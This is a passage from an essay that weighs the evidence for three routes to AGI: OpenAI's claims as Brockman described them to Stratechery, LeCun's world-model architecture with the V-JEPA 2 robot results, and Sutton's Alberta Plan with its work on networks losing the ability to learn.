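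Continual learning is the main reason for doubt. When the Stratechery interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning after its training, Brockman said that whether memory sits in the model's parameters, and even whether the model is a transformer, "are details". He thinks the important thing is whether the system can learn from its users and adapt to them. That is a sensible way to define AGI, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI has the ideas needed to build it. OpenAI already has what it needs if saved notes turn out to be enough for this kind of learning, but if they stop helping after a few weeks of difficult work, AGI may require an idea that nobody has found.

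Brockman also told Stratechery that two years earlier, "we would have said" that models needed extremely long contexts, but that short contexts with written notes had gone "unreasonably far". Two years before the interview was the autumn of 2024, a few months before Altman's post. If "we" means OpenAI, the company was confident that it knew how to build AGI while expecting a different solution to one of the hardest remaining problems from the one Brockman described. Altman could still have been right, because he may have meant that OpenAI had a general method for finding solutions, but that would be a weaker claim than the one he seemed to make.

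Brockman declined to discuss Astra's architecture, so outsiders can't check whether the ideas behind it will also supply what is missing. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, 76 per cent of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But most of the respondents were academics, and they answered before GPT-5 or Astra existed. Researchers have also underestimated AI's progress before. The respondents and OpenAI could also both be right, because the company has added new kinds of training and memory to its models as well as making them larger, and respondents might not have counted that as scaling a current approach.

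An outsider can make a rough estimate of the probability that OpenAI has all the necessary ideas. Suppose a developer that had them would be eight times as likely to produce OpenAI's record as one that lacked some. That ratio is a guess, and probably a generous one. It would raise a starting probability of 2 per cent to 14 per cent, and one of 10 per cent to 47 per cent. The higher starting figure is easier to defend for OpenAI than for most projects, because it uses neural networks and scaling, the two approaches that earlier succeeded despite doubts. But anyone who starts at 10 per cent for that reason has already counted part of the record, and should use a ratio below eight. Altman's claim is therefore quite plausible, and much more so than it would be from a company with no results, but OpenAI has not demonstrated it.

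### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun, who kept working on neural networks when they were unpopular, thinks language models are the wrong route. In a 2022 paper he proposed an architecture with six parts: perception, a world model, a cost module that rates how good or bad a situation is, an actor that proposes actions, a short-term memory, and a configurator that sets up the others for each task. The world model predicts what would happen after each possible action, and the system chooses the actions whose predicted results have the lowest cost.

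His main idea is that the world model should predict abstract descriptions instead of every detail. A program that predicts every pixel of a video wastes computation on details that nobody could foresee, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. LeCun's method, called a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), first turns each part of the video into a more abstract description. It then predicts the description of the missing part from that of the visible part. Giving everything the same description would make every prediction correct, so the training has to prevent this.

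In June 2025 LeCun and colleagues at Meta published V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of internet video. They trained a version on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, with no rewards for the tasks it would be tested on, and used it to control robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the recordings. For simple movements, they gave it one picture of the desired result. For moving an object to a new place, they also gave it a picture of the object grasped and another of the object near its destination. With this help, it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of attempts, and a box in 65 per cent.

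This is good evidence for a promising idea, but it comes mostly from the developers. They released the code and the trained model, so others can check the work, which isn't possible with Astra. They disclosed that they had tried several camera positions by hand before choosing one that worked well, so the reported success rates may overstate how well a robot would do without that adjustment. The experiment tested perception, prediction and short-range planning, but not the whole architecture. In the 2022 paper, LeCun left open how the configurator would learn to divide a complicated task into smaller goals, which is a large part of what a general planner has to do.

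LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to pursue the programme. He has most of a theory and working versions of some components, but he hasn't shown that the complete set would produce general intelligence. Even if he is right that language models will fall short, his own design could also fail.

### Sutton's plan for learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, also published an alternative, the Alberta Plan, with Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski in 2022. It sets out twelve steps towards an agent that learns continually from its own experience. The early steps concern simple continual learning, and later ones add planning and the discovery of useful abstractions. The three presented it as a research plan, acknowledging that much of the work was still to come.

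Marcus has since emphasized a message in which Sutton praised his arguments about the limits of language models. Sutton's essay recommended methods that let machines discover things for themselves, and language models get most of their knowledge from what people have written. His praise is therefore less of a reversal than R&D World suggests when it describes a change of course by the man who taught the field to trust computing power.

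The best evidence for part of his programme is a paper he and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs, then trained the same network on thousands of new pairs, one after another. With standard training, the network gradually lost its ability to learn. In one version of the experiment, its accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early pair to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the accuracy of a very simple model with no hidden layers. When the researchers repeatedly reset a few of the network's least useful units during training, it continued to learn.

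Other groups, including one at Google DeepMind, have also found that networks lose the ability to learn, so the problem does not depend on one laboratory's methods. Sutton and his colleagues have found a real defect in standard training and a remedy that works in fairly small networks. The remedy has a much shorter track record than the problem, and it addresses only half of continual learning, because a network that can keep learning may still forget what it learned before. To support a claim about AGI, someone would have to apply the remedy to a large model and show that the model keeps acquiring skills for months without losing old ones.
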